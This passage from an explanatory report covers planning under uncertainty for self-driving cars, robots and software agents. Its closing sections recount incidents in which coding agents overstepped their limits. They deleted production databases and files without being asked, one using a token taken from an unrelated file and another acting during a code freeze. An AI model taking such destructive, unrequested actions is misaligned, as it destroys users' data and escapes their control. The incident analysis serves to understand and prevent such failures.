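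| TransFuser | 58%, 31.8 s | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 52%, 19.9 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
| Speed tracking | 70%, 13.2 s | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 66%, 18.5 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

The column headings give the car's starting distance and speed, and each cell gives the share of safe trials and the travel time. The tolerance ε was 0.05 in the first and third columns and 0.1 in the others.

Over all five starts, the certificate and worst-case braking were each safe in 248 of 250 trials, but the certificate needed 43 percent less time. This supports weighing the risk instead of reacting to its existence, at least compared with this rather crude form of worst-case control.

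Some of the other results are hard to explain. For example, plain speed tracking had no failures when the car started from 180 metres at 2 metres per second. The car averaged about 5.5 metres per second from that start and nearly 13 from the 120-metre, 6-metre-per-second start, so it evidently wasn't just holding its starting speed. Low speed can't fully explain the lack of failures, because the car averaged only 4 metres per second from the nearest start and still failed in a tenth of the trials. The timing of its arrival relative to the pedestrians probably mattered too.

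The reachable-set method is meant to guarantee that the car never collides, yet it did collide. Wang and colleagues explain that the method's model of the car was not perfectly accurate. It planned with a simple formula for position and speed, while the simulator moved the car in a more complicated way. The certificate uses a similar formula to choose its acceleration, but its table came from runs in the simulator, so the probabilities already reflected how the car actually moved.

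That was a large advantage. The table also came from the same truck and the same pattern of pedestrian arrivals as the test, so the certificate's prior was almost perfect. In further runs with more frequent pedestrians or none, the car adjusted its speed and got through safely. Those runs show that the controller responds to the probabilities in its table, but not what happens when those probabilities are wrong.

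TransFuser had the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues took it as published, without retraining, and they suspect that the scene was too unlike its training data. It slowed down for trees and street lights and then hit pedestrians. (Its 53 percent can't be right for 50 trials, which would mean 26.5 safe ones.)

### What 49 safe trials can show

If a controller is safe in 49 of 50 trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 10.6 percent, using a 95 percent confidence interval. The result therefore doesn't confirm that the controller meets the 95 percent target from the 120-metre start. A controller that was safe only 93 percent of the time would do at least this well in about one in eight sets of 50 trials. Pooling all 250 trials narrows the range to roughly 0.1 to 2.9 percent, but it mixes different starts and tolerances.

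Confirming that an event is very rare takes an impractical number of trials. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car collides on fewer than one passage in 10,000 takes about 30,000 consecutive trials without a collision.

The simulated hazard was also frequent. After the first pedestrian, another set out about every six seconds on average, which is more like a busy crosswalk than an ordinary parked truck. A tolerance of 0.05 would be unacceptable on a road, because a car that used the full tolerance would hit someone on one passage in 20. With a tolerance of one in a million, counting collisions would take many millions of simulated runs for each position and speed in the table, so the certificate would need a better way to estimate rare risks. Wang and colleagues allow for other estimation methods, but they didn't test the controller at a tolerance that low.

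### Where the prior comes from

Chen and colleagues measured how much the starting belief matters by giving the same planner four different ones, with 600 runs for each.

| Starting belief | Collisions | Average time to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 20% | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 40% | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 80% | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The highest belief, 80 percent, did best, but every test scene had a pedestrian in it, so the correct belief was 100 percent. On a street where nearly every parked truck has nobody behind it, a belief of 80 percent would mostly cause needless braking.

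The obvious way to get a better figure is to count past cases. If a fleet has passed 20,000 parked trucks and someone stepped out 20 times, the starting estimate is 0.1 percent. But an average over a whole city is far too low for a school at drop-off time. A narrower category fits the situation better but has less data. If the fleet has passed only 40 trucks at schools during drop-off, and someone stepped out twice, the estimate is 5 percent, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 17 percent.

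The Munich planner avoids this problem by having its designers assign a probability to each kind of place on the map. Those probabilities can account for a bus stop, but not for a bus standing there with its doors open. Chen and colleagues propose using a vision-language model, which can interpret images and describe them in words, to set the starting belief from the scene. Such a model might well recognise a crossing guard or a group of children, both of which were near the Waymo in Santa Monica. It would also have to turn what it recognises into an accurate probability, which Chen and colleagues didn't test. The experiments on phantoms and certificates described here took place almost entirely in simulators, where the researchers decide how often people appear. Moller and colleagues, who give different kinds of phantom different behaviour, say their method still needs real-world validation.

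The planner's initial probability that a hazard is hidden in a blind spot should be above zero, because under Bayes' rule no indirect evidence can raise a probability of zero.

### Who sets the tolerance

Wang and colleagues leave the choice of ε to system designers. Chen and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could offer distinct driving profiles to suit safety requirements and users' preferences. But a passenger who picks a faster profile saves a second or two at each parked truck, while a pedestrian who never agreed to it bears most of the added risk.

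In Chen and colleagues' results, raising the starting belief from zero to 80 percent added 2.2 seconds per passage and prevented about 70 collisions for every 100 pedestrians who stepped out. As a rough estimate, if the delay is the same when nobody is there and someone steps out on one passage in 1,000, preventing one collision adds about 53 minutes of delay, spread over many journeys. Hardly anyone would object to that. If someone steps out on one passage in a million, preventing one collision adds about 37 days of delay, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept it. Engineers can calculate these delays but have no special authority to decide how much delay the public should accept.

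A limit on the risk of each passage also protects some pedestrians much better than others. With ε at one in 10,000, if somebody steps out on one passage in ten, the car may hit at most one in 1,000 of those people. On a quiet street where somebody steps out on one passage in 1,000, the same limit allows the car to hit one in ten. People who step out on the quiet street can therefore be in more danger because so few people do so there. A regulator who found this unacceptable could set a second limit on the chance of hitting a person if one steps out. That would bring back some of the caution of worst-case planning and some of its delay.

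## Looking, probing or asking before acting

A planner that can't see behind a truck has to accept delay or risk, and it may do better by first getting a clearer view. A car can move sideways in its lane to see past the truck, a robot can ask which of two bowls its owner meant, and a software agent can do a dry run of a command. Each of these has drawbacks too, so the planner needs a way to tell when the extra information is worth getting.

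### What a look is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which an observation is expected to reduce the loss from the decision that follows. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to decision theorists of the 1960s and use it to decide when an AI agent should question its user. In terms of losses, it is

value = (expected loss of the best action now) − (average expected loss of the best action after seeing the result)

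In the earlier example, the hazard has a probability of 0.001 and would cause a loss of 10,000, while waiting causes a loss of 1. Without a look, the planner waits. We now assume that a look detects a hazard that is present 95 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm.

- With probability 0.00095, the look finds a hazard. The planner waits and loses 1.
- With probability 0.99905, the look finds nothing. The chance of a hazard falls to about 1 in 20,000, so going has an expected loss of about 0.5, and the planner goes.

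With the look, the average loss is 0.00095 × 1 + 0.99905 × 0.5005, or about 0.501. This reduces the loss by 1 − 0.501, so the look is worth taking if it adds a loss of less than about 0.5.

A less reliable look can be worth nothing at all. If it misses more than about one hazard in ten, going still has an expected loss above 1 after a clear result. The planner would then wait whatever the look showed, so it might as well not look. The value also depends on how likely the hazard was to begin with:

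| Hazard probability | Best action without a look | Expected loss without a look | Value of the 95% look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Go | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.0001 | Either | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | Wait | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | Wait | 1 | 0 |

The look is worth most when going and waiting are equally good. If the probability of a hazard is 0.01, as it might be at a school at drop-off time, a clear result from this look isn't reassuring enough to justify going. A clear result from a look that caught 99.9 percent of hazards would justify going, and that look would be worth about 0.89.

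These figures assume that waiting resolves the problem, which it doesn't if the truck is parked. Suppose the only safe alternative to going is a detour with a loss of 60. Without a look, the planner should go, at an expected loss of 10. The 95 percent look cuts that loss to about 0.56, so the look is now worth about 9.4. A car stuck behind a parked truck should therefore usually try to see more before it does anything else.

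### Choosing where to look

Drivers check over their shoulder before changing lanes, but not when driving straight on. A car is just as likely to be in the blind spot either way, but it would change what the driver does only when changing lanes. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to cameras whose full-resolution images take too long to process. The software first runs a quick detector on a shrunken image and lets the planner choose an action. It then adds an imaginary object at one grid point after another and checks whether the planner would choose differently. It runs the full-resolution detector only on the parts of the image where an object would change the action, and on the detections that led to the current action. If the action changes, it repeats the process.

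On three sets of driving recordings, the method chose the same action as full processing on about 98 percent of frames while using about a quarter of the pixels. Most frames presumably call for no braking, so high agreement is easy to reach. Correcting the quick detector's wrong actions is a better test, and the method corrected 7 to 9 percentage points more of them than using a uniformly shrunken image with the same number of pixels did.

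An action counts as "wrong" if it differs from the one based on the full-resolution detector, so the method can't correct anything that detector also misses. The method also leaves out how likely an object is at each point, which a full calculation of the value of information would include. More pixels won't show what is behind a truck, so the car has to move to see that.

### Moving to see more

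*Active perception* means moving a sensor, or the whole robot, to get a better view. Suppose a car is following a truck that is 2.5 metres wide, with the car's sensor centred on the truck's rear and 10 metres behind it. The sensor can see only 28 metres along the middle of the oncoming lane, which is 3.5 metres to its left. If the car drops back to 20 metres, it can see 56 metres. If it stays at 10 metres but moves 0.75 metres to the left, which a car of normal width can do without leaving its lane, it can see 55 metres. If it does both, it can see 110 metres.

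Creeping forward at a blind corner works in a similar way. Suppose a wall ends at the corner, 3 metres to the side of the car's sensor, and the middle of the lane the car must cross is 3 metres beyond the line of the wall. When the sensor is s metres short of that line, it can see 3(s + 3)/s metres along the lane. That is 6 metres from 3 metres back, 12 from 1 metre and 21 from half a metre, so the last half metre of creeping adds more to the view than the 2 metres before it.

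Some designers make a planner seek better views by adding a visibility term to its objective. Firoozi and colleagues get some of the same effect without such a term by keeping their robot a minimum distance from anywhere a hidden pedestrian could reach, which indirectly widens its view. But a car that leaves its normal path to see better can be hard for others to predict. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) objects that expert drivers usually keep to their intended path at ordinary blind junctions.

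### A game against a hidden opponent

Planners that use reachable sets usually avoid everywhere a hidden car could reach during the whole planning period, without accounting for what the self-driving car will see along the way. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) accounts for these later observations. It treats the problem as a pursuit game in which a hidden road user tries to hit the self-driving car and the car tries to escape. A plan that is safe against a road user trying to cause a collision is also safe against a careless one with the same limits on speed and acceleration.

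The game has two stages. At first the pursuer can see the car but the car can't see the pursuer, so the car has to commit to a path. Once the pursuer comes into view, the car can respond to each of its moves. Zhang and Fisac solve the second stage first:

1. For each state the car could be in, they find the *danger zone*. This contains every state from which the pursuer could force a collision even if the car saw it and responded as well as possible.
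2. For each path the car might take, they find the *forward hidden set*. This contains every state the pursuer could have reached by a given time without coming into the car's view.
3. They accept the path only if the two sets never overlap.

They prove that the car can guarantee its safety against one hidden pursuer if such a path exists, and only then.

In the earlier hidden-lane example, the car needed 3 seconds to cross and hidden traffic could travel at 15 metres per second. As long as the car can still stop before the lane, the danger zone is empty. Once it can't, the zone covers the last 45 metres of the lane before the crossing, because a vehicle there could arrive before the car has cleared it. If the car will be able to see 45 metres by that point, it can keep going towards the junction now, even though it can currently see only 30. A planner that considered only the current view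 would plan to stop.

Nyberg and colleagues also consider what the car will be able to see later when planning its path, but their car's only fallback is to brake. Zhang and Fisac's car can also accelerate out of the way or return to its lane.

Zhang and Fisac tested the method in three scenes in the CARLA simulator, against a planner that avoids the full reachable set. At a blind summit, their car drove faster than the other planner's. At a T-junction partly hidden by parked trucks, the other planner's car stopped and never crossed. Their car slowed on the approach. In one run, it detected another vehicle, calculated that the vehicle was not in the danger zone, and accelerated across. In another, the vehicle came into view earlier and was a threat, so the car stopped, let it pass, and then crossed.

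In the third scene, the car began 10 metres behind a truck, both travelling at 12 metres per second. It first slowed down, widening the gap and getting a better view of oncoming traffic. It then moved into the oncoming lane and held a steady speed, ready to drop back, until it had seen enough road ahead of the truck to finish overtaking. In a second run, an oncoming vehicle appeared sooner, and the car went back behind the truck. The other planner never tried to overtake. The car slowed down for a better view, even though its goal didn't reward looking, because it was searching several seconds ahead for the path that made the most progress, and that path began with getting a better view.

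These are single demonstrations, so they don't provide a collision rate. Like the simulation by Nyberg and colleagues, they assume perfect detection of everything in view. The game covers only one hidden opponent at a time, so the car has to avoid the full reachable sets of any others, which can make it freeze again on a busy road.

### When looking is dangerous

At the blind corner, the car needs to see 45 metres of the lane before it can cross, so its sensor has to come within about 20 centimetres of the line of the wall. If the sensor is on the roof, 2 metres behind the front bumper, the bumper is then 1.8 metres past the wall. If the lane begins 1.5 metres past the wall, the front of the car is 30 centimetres into the lane before the car can see whether traffic is coming.

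The value of a look has to be weighed against the risk of taking it. In the first example, the look was worth about 0.5 and the penalty for a collision was 10,000, so the look isn't worth taking if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a collision. A sensor in the front bumper avoids most of the problem at this corner. Creeping out very slowly also helps because it gives other drivers time to see the car and move over, though this depends on them paying attention.

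A car can avoid the risk if roadside sensors send it their data. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) describes a test-track trial in which a roadside lidar alerted a car to vehicles and pedestrians before its own camera could detect them.

### Deciding when to ask

Some blind spots concern what a person wants or knows, and no sensor can resolve them. If someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot has to guess or ask. A language model can give each option a confidence score, but the scores may be badly wrong, so a rule such as "ask if the score is below 80 percent" has no predictable error rate. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, instead sets the threshold from past cases.

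Suppose the robot's designers want the right option to survive the threshold at least 80 percent of the time.

1. They collect nine practice instructions and label the right action for each.
2. They record the score that the model gave to the right action each time. From highest to lowest, the scores are 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.31 and 0.12.
3. They multiply one more than the number of cases by the target, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score, 0.31, becomes the threshold.
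4. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.31.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.40, both remain options and the robot asks which one to pick up. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

The threshold works because the new case comes from the same source as the practice cases. The score of its right answer is therefore equally likely to fall in any of the ten places above, between or below the nine recorded scores. Only two of those places are below 0.31, so the robot drops the right answer at most 20 percent of the time. This limit holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but the threshold then comes out low, more options pass, and the robot asks more often.

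Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used this method with PaLM 2, a Google language model, and 400 practice cases. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, though it knew only some of them. With a target of 75 percent, it completed 74 percent of 50 trials, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help. It asked at 58 percent of the steps and at least once in 92 percent of the trials. With a simpler method that used the same scores, it had to ask at 72 percent of the steps to plan equally well. In a simulation with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, the original method still met its target but required asking in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

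The guarantee is an average over cases like the practice ones. If 5 percent of a robot's tasks involve the microwave, the robot could get all of them wrong and still meet a 95 percent target by getting everything else right. The guarantee may not hold at all in a different kitchen. It also covers only the choice of action. Ren and colleagues' robot chose the right plan in 87 percent of trials in an office kitchen but completed the task in only 76 percent.

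The guarantee also assumes that the model has a correct description of the objects in front of the robot. If the camera misses a plastic bowl next to a metal one, the model has only one bowl to choose from, and the robot may confidently put the metal bowl in the microwave. Although the method can detect that an instruction is ambiguous, it can't detect that the robot has failed to see an object.

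### What language-model agents ask

Language-model agents now often have a tool for asking the user questions and decide when to use it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 office tasks that were each missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both the necessary questions that AI systems failed to ask and the needless ones they asked. In each database or programming task, they removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information. The results for the database tasks, with three attempts per task, were as follows.

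| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |

The drop in solved tasks is steeper than it would be in most real work, because a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. But the models could do the tasks, and they didn't ask about many of the gaps, while close to half or more of their questions were about things that didn't matter. Most of the gaps also became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task but not explore the database, it asked about just 11 percent of the gaps, so a round of questions at the start isn't enough.

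Newer models still have trouble choosing what to ask. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans, in which a simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the records. For each fact, an exact solver computed the loss that even the safest plan would risk if the agent didn't know whether the fact was true, a worst-case counterpart to the value of information. Some facts were paired with a similar fact that had no effect on the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affected the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline did not.

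The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the look-alikes. All four models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when the models had every fact from the start. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of them, asked 11.2 questions per task on one group of large problems but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered. The test is somewhat artificial, because the operator wouldn't answer "any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher probably would. But real people can also be less helpful than simulated ones. After a wrong plan, human operators left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43 percent of replies, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary simulated user.

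*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 percent were about something the user had already stated and 23 percent were about neither. Some questions about stated requirements may still have been useful, since agents often asked them to confirm a step with users who wanted to review it first. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer can be valuable because it changes what the agent is authorised to do, as well as because it changes what the agent believes.

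An AI system should also be more willing to ask when a wrong guess could do more damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied whether the same instruction applied to a contained test system or to a shared one where mistakes couldn't be undone. This barely changed how often coding agents went ahead.

When an agent asks also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, the first question came on average 43 percent of the way through the session for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven models cancelled a customer's flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and by then asking could not bring back the seat. The test used 263 pairs of tasks, in which one version was safe to carry out and the other called for the agent to refuse or ask. On average,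 17 models handled 80.6 percent of the safe versions correctly and 59.1 percent of the others. The best model got both versions right in 59.5 percent of pairs, so simply telling agents to stop more often would not fix the problem.

Dong and colleagues have the model itself estimate the value of each question. It lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, imagines the answers, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. In 18 of 20 test conditions, this did as well as or better than the best hand-tuned alternative. But every number in the calculation comes from the model, so if it leaves out the possibility that matters, it will see no value in asking about it. Training can also help. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked about 85.6 percent of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 83.95 percent of cases across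 both vague and clear instructions.

### When the person is wrong

Needless questions also make the useful ones less effective. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been fine, but if a user has stopped reading them and approves everything, the agent learns nothing from the answer.

Even a careful person can give an AI system a wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.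 Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus. There was no crash.

The car had been doing the right thing until it asked. It should treat the answer as evidence to weigh against its own estimate. Suppose the car estimated a 90 percent chance that the signals were active, and remote workers give the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. If a worker answers "No", Bayes' rule still leaves a 32 percent chance that the signals are active, which is far too high to drive past children.

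Even that figure holds only if the worker's mistakes are independent of the car's. The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No". But if a remote worker sees only the car's own camera images, glare or an obstruction that confuses the software may confuse the worker too, making the answer much less useful than an independent check. A person at the roadside or a camera on the bus would have a different view.

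## How software agents damage things they did not check

The Waymo in Austin drove past a school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. In the software incidents described here, the agent ran a command without asking anyone, and the command affected things the agent had not checked.

A *tool-using agent* is a language model that acts by running commands or calling software services. A program runs each command the model writes and adds the printed text to the model's input before the model writes the next one. Some agents also receive screenshots, but most coding agents receive only this text. If a command changes 50,000 files and prints only "done", that word is all the information the agent receives about the result.

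Many of a software agent's blind spots are things it hasn't looked up, though it could often do so in a second or two by listing a folder or reading a manual page. Its view is rarely blocked the way a parked truck blocks a driver's.

### What the output leaves out

A *credential*, such as a password or an access token, is usually just a string of characters. The string doesn't show whether it opens a test database, the live one, or both, or whether it allows deleting as well as reading.

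Agents can also mistake what a name refers to. On Linux and macOS, the variable HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. OpenAI has attributed some deletions by its model GPT-5.6 to a mistake with this variable. The model, which had full access to the machine, tried to point HOME at a temporary folder but deleted the real home folder instead. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar mistake by an Anthropic model, which mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup.

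The output also rarely shows who else depends on a resource. An agent may see a *volume*, a virtual disk rented from a hosting company, as just an ID and perhaps a name, with no mention of the customers whose bookings are stored on it.

Many commands print nothing when they succeed. The CyberSec Guru describes a case at the Mythic Society in India, where the director of a project to preserve historical inscriptions used Claude Code to clear an application's cache. The agent wrote a command to find each cache folder and pass its name to a second command, which would delete the folder's contents. But it put the placeholder for the name inside the wrong kind of quotation marks, so the computer filled it in too early, while it was still empty. As a result, the second command became an instruction to delete everything under "/", the top of the file system. The agent's command also discarded error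 messages, so even failed attempts to delete protected files would have printed nothing.

Finally, what an agent read ten minutes ago may no longer be true. In its safety documentation for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reports that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. This may be because an unexpected change looks like an error, and reverting it restores the files to the state the agent last saw.

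Even a fresh reading can be ambiguous. Meirelon, a customer of the hosting company Railway, kept repeating commands to delete volumes that still appeared in the list, and reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the commands had no effect. The commands had worked, but Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the owner wants them back, and lists them during that time.

### A token that opened more than its owner knew

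PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that those firms relied on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match.
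2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, which hosted the data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production data. The deletion took 9 seconds.

Through its tools, the agent had found a credential mismatch, a working token and a volume ID, but none of these established that the volume belonged only to staging. A read-only request for the volume's details would presumably have shown which environment used it.

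The agent could also have looked up what deleting a volume does. In a Railway forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked for help after deleting the wrong volume on April 13. That volume also held production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion request took effect immediately and permanently, as the company's documentation stated. Crane quotes another line of the documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

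Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could delete volumes. So if the agent had asked about the token's permissions, it might have got a wrong answer. Asking "may I delete this volume?" would have been much more useful, because Crane could have answered without knowing anything about tokens.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to the whole account and that Railway carried out the deletion immediately, although its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway has since added the same delay to requests sent by software.

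The two accounts disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens already existed, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. He doesn't say that a project token could also be restricted to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, and he mentions detailed permissions only for a system designed for outside apps. Crane therefore seems to be wrong that tokens couldn't be limited at all, but right that an ordinary user could easily create one that was far too powerful.

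The accounts also describe different losses because they were written at different times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane believed the recent backups were gone and had restored a three-month-old copy. Rental firms had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so Crane had an incomplete view as well.

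Abdelwahab argues that a human knows "production" and "staging" mean different things, while an agent often doesn't. That may be true on average, but a customer had deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier, which suggests that people can lose track of the difference too.

### A comparison that emptied a database

In July 2026 a developer lost the database of a personal website after giving Claude Opus 5 direct access to it, with permission to run commands and fix problems. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab.

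The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. It ran "migrate diff", which compares two versions of that structure but can also erase a database. One of the command's options takes the address of a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds to make the comparison, and the agent supplied the address of the live database instead.

Prisma emptied the database and began to rebuild it from an out-of-date folder of instructions. The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews, almost 130 entries about software tools and 21 sets of comparison settings. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old instructions didn't include them. The developer could recover much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site.

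Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. Judging by the command, the agent may just as well have identified the database correctly and wrongly assumed that a comparison would leave it unchanged. A clear "PRODUCTION" label would help with the first mistake but might not prevent the second. To rule out both mistakes, the agent needed to compare the database's address with the one the website used and read what Prisma does with a shadow database.

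### A copy with links back to the original

The deletion of 48,218 files in September 2026 began with a request to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the developer's project. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account, again based on the developer's post. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so Claude Code wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

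Deleting the mirror was reasonable, since the developer wanted a new one. But the agent's script treated everything it could reach through the mirror's folder as part of the mirror. The folder contained 614 junctions, the Windows links described earlier, and the script deleted live files through them but left the junctions in place.

As a precaution, deletion scripts often check that every file's path begins with the name of the intended folder. Here that check could have passed for every file, because a file reached through a junction has a path that begins with the mirror's name, wherever the file is stored. The agent needed to find out where each path led. This is fairly easy on Windows, where the ordinary folder listing labels junctions.

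The agent might also have noticed the problem from the number of files. The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror. The developer attributes the rest to the live project. If the agent had counted the files the same way before deleting them, it would have found more than seven times as many as the mirror contained. But it would have needed to know roughly how many files the mirror should contain to see that the count was wrong.

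The script also deleted files in the project's Git folder, which stores earlier versions of the code, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. An agent can often check for another copy before deleting files, and a mistaken deletion matters much less if one exists.

The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. That was better than carrying on, which agents did in most of the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected. But the script had been deleting about 540 files a second, and it had finished by the time the agent discovered the damage.

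### A folder that was never created

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, asked it to move some files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the command to create a new folder failed, and the agent continued as if the folder existed.

On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Suppose an agent moves "notes.txt" to a folder called "archive" that doesn't exist, and the file is renamed "archive". If the agent then moves "budget.txt" to the same destination, that file also becomes "archive" and replaces the first one. Each further move would replace the file before it. Slashdot reports that only the last file survived in Gupta's case.

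So a series of moves could succeed without putting any files where the agent expected them. If the agent had listed the new folder before the first move, it would have found the problem while all the files were intact. Listing it after the first move would have limited the damage to one renamed file, which is easy to find and restore. Google had not responded to Mashable's request for comment when Mashable published its story.

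The agent really did move the files, but the destination folder did not exist. One news summary in the database gets this backwards by describing the agent as having "hallucinated a series of file operations".

### What an apology can tell an investigator

Gemini CLI produced a message accusing itself of "gross incompetence", and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane calls the PocketOS agent's message a confession and treats it as testimony.

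When someone asks a language model why it did something, the model generates an answer from the conversation so far. The answer can be accurate about the commands and their results, because the conversation contains them. But the conversation doesn't record the computation that led the model to choose a command. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which is plausible, but no other published evidence supports it. The agent also wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, which an investigator could check in the session log.

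The same caution applies to Gemini CLI's message that the folder command "likely failed silently", which the model wrote after its searches for the files had failed. The surviving file is better evidence that the command failed, because its name matched the missing folder's.

News reports often lead with the apology and can get simpler facts wrong. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) introduces Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", though it later says correctly that Cursor ran on Anthropic's model. Cursor controlled the tool, Anthropic had trained the model, and Railway had decided that one request could delete a volume immediately, so readers who confuse the companies may also misjudge which of them could have prevented the loss.

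### How common is this?

Published incidents can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many agent sessions they came from. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Its list is more useful as a source of cases to investigate than as a measurement.

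The same number of public reports can result from very different rates of damage. Suppose agents run 10 million sessions a week. If one session in a million destroys something important and every victim posts about it, the public sees 520 reports a year. The public would see the same number if one session in 10,000 destroyed something important and only one victim in a hundred posted, even though the damage would be a hundred times as common.

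Some of the reports may not describe damage by an agent. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes losing about 240 gigabytes during a Codex session, mostly from a Downloads folder the user had moved to another drive. A later post in the thread describes a friend's Mac, whose Documents folder lost its contents on September 22, 2026, the day the friend first used Codex. But the session log contains no command to delete or move that folder, and the settings allowed the agent to write only to a subfolder. The app may have caused the loss in a way the log didn't record, or something else may have.

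Agents sometimes delete things for reasons other than a blind spot. In *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, Nolan (2025) reports that an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. If the agent had been told about the freeze, its main failure was ignoring an instruction, and a better view of the database might not have helped.

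The risk also depends on how people use the agents. Fortune (2026) notes that Claude Code lets users require approval for certain actions, but that some programmers prefer to let it act without approval, partly to save time.

Laboratory tests at least have a known number of trials. OpenAI scores its coding models on how well they avoid destructive actions, with 1 as a perfect score. OwnYourAI reproduces the results:

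| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
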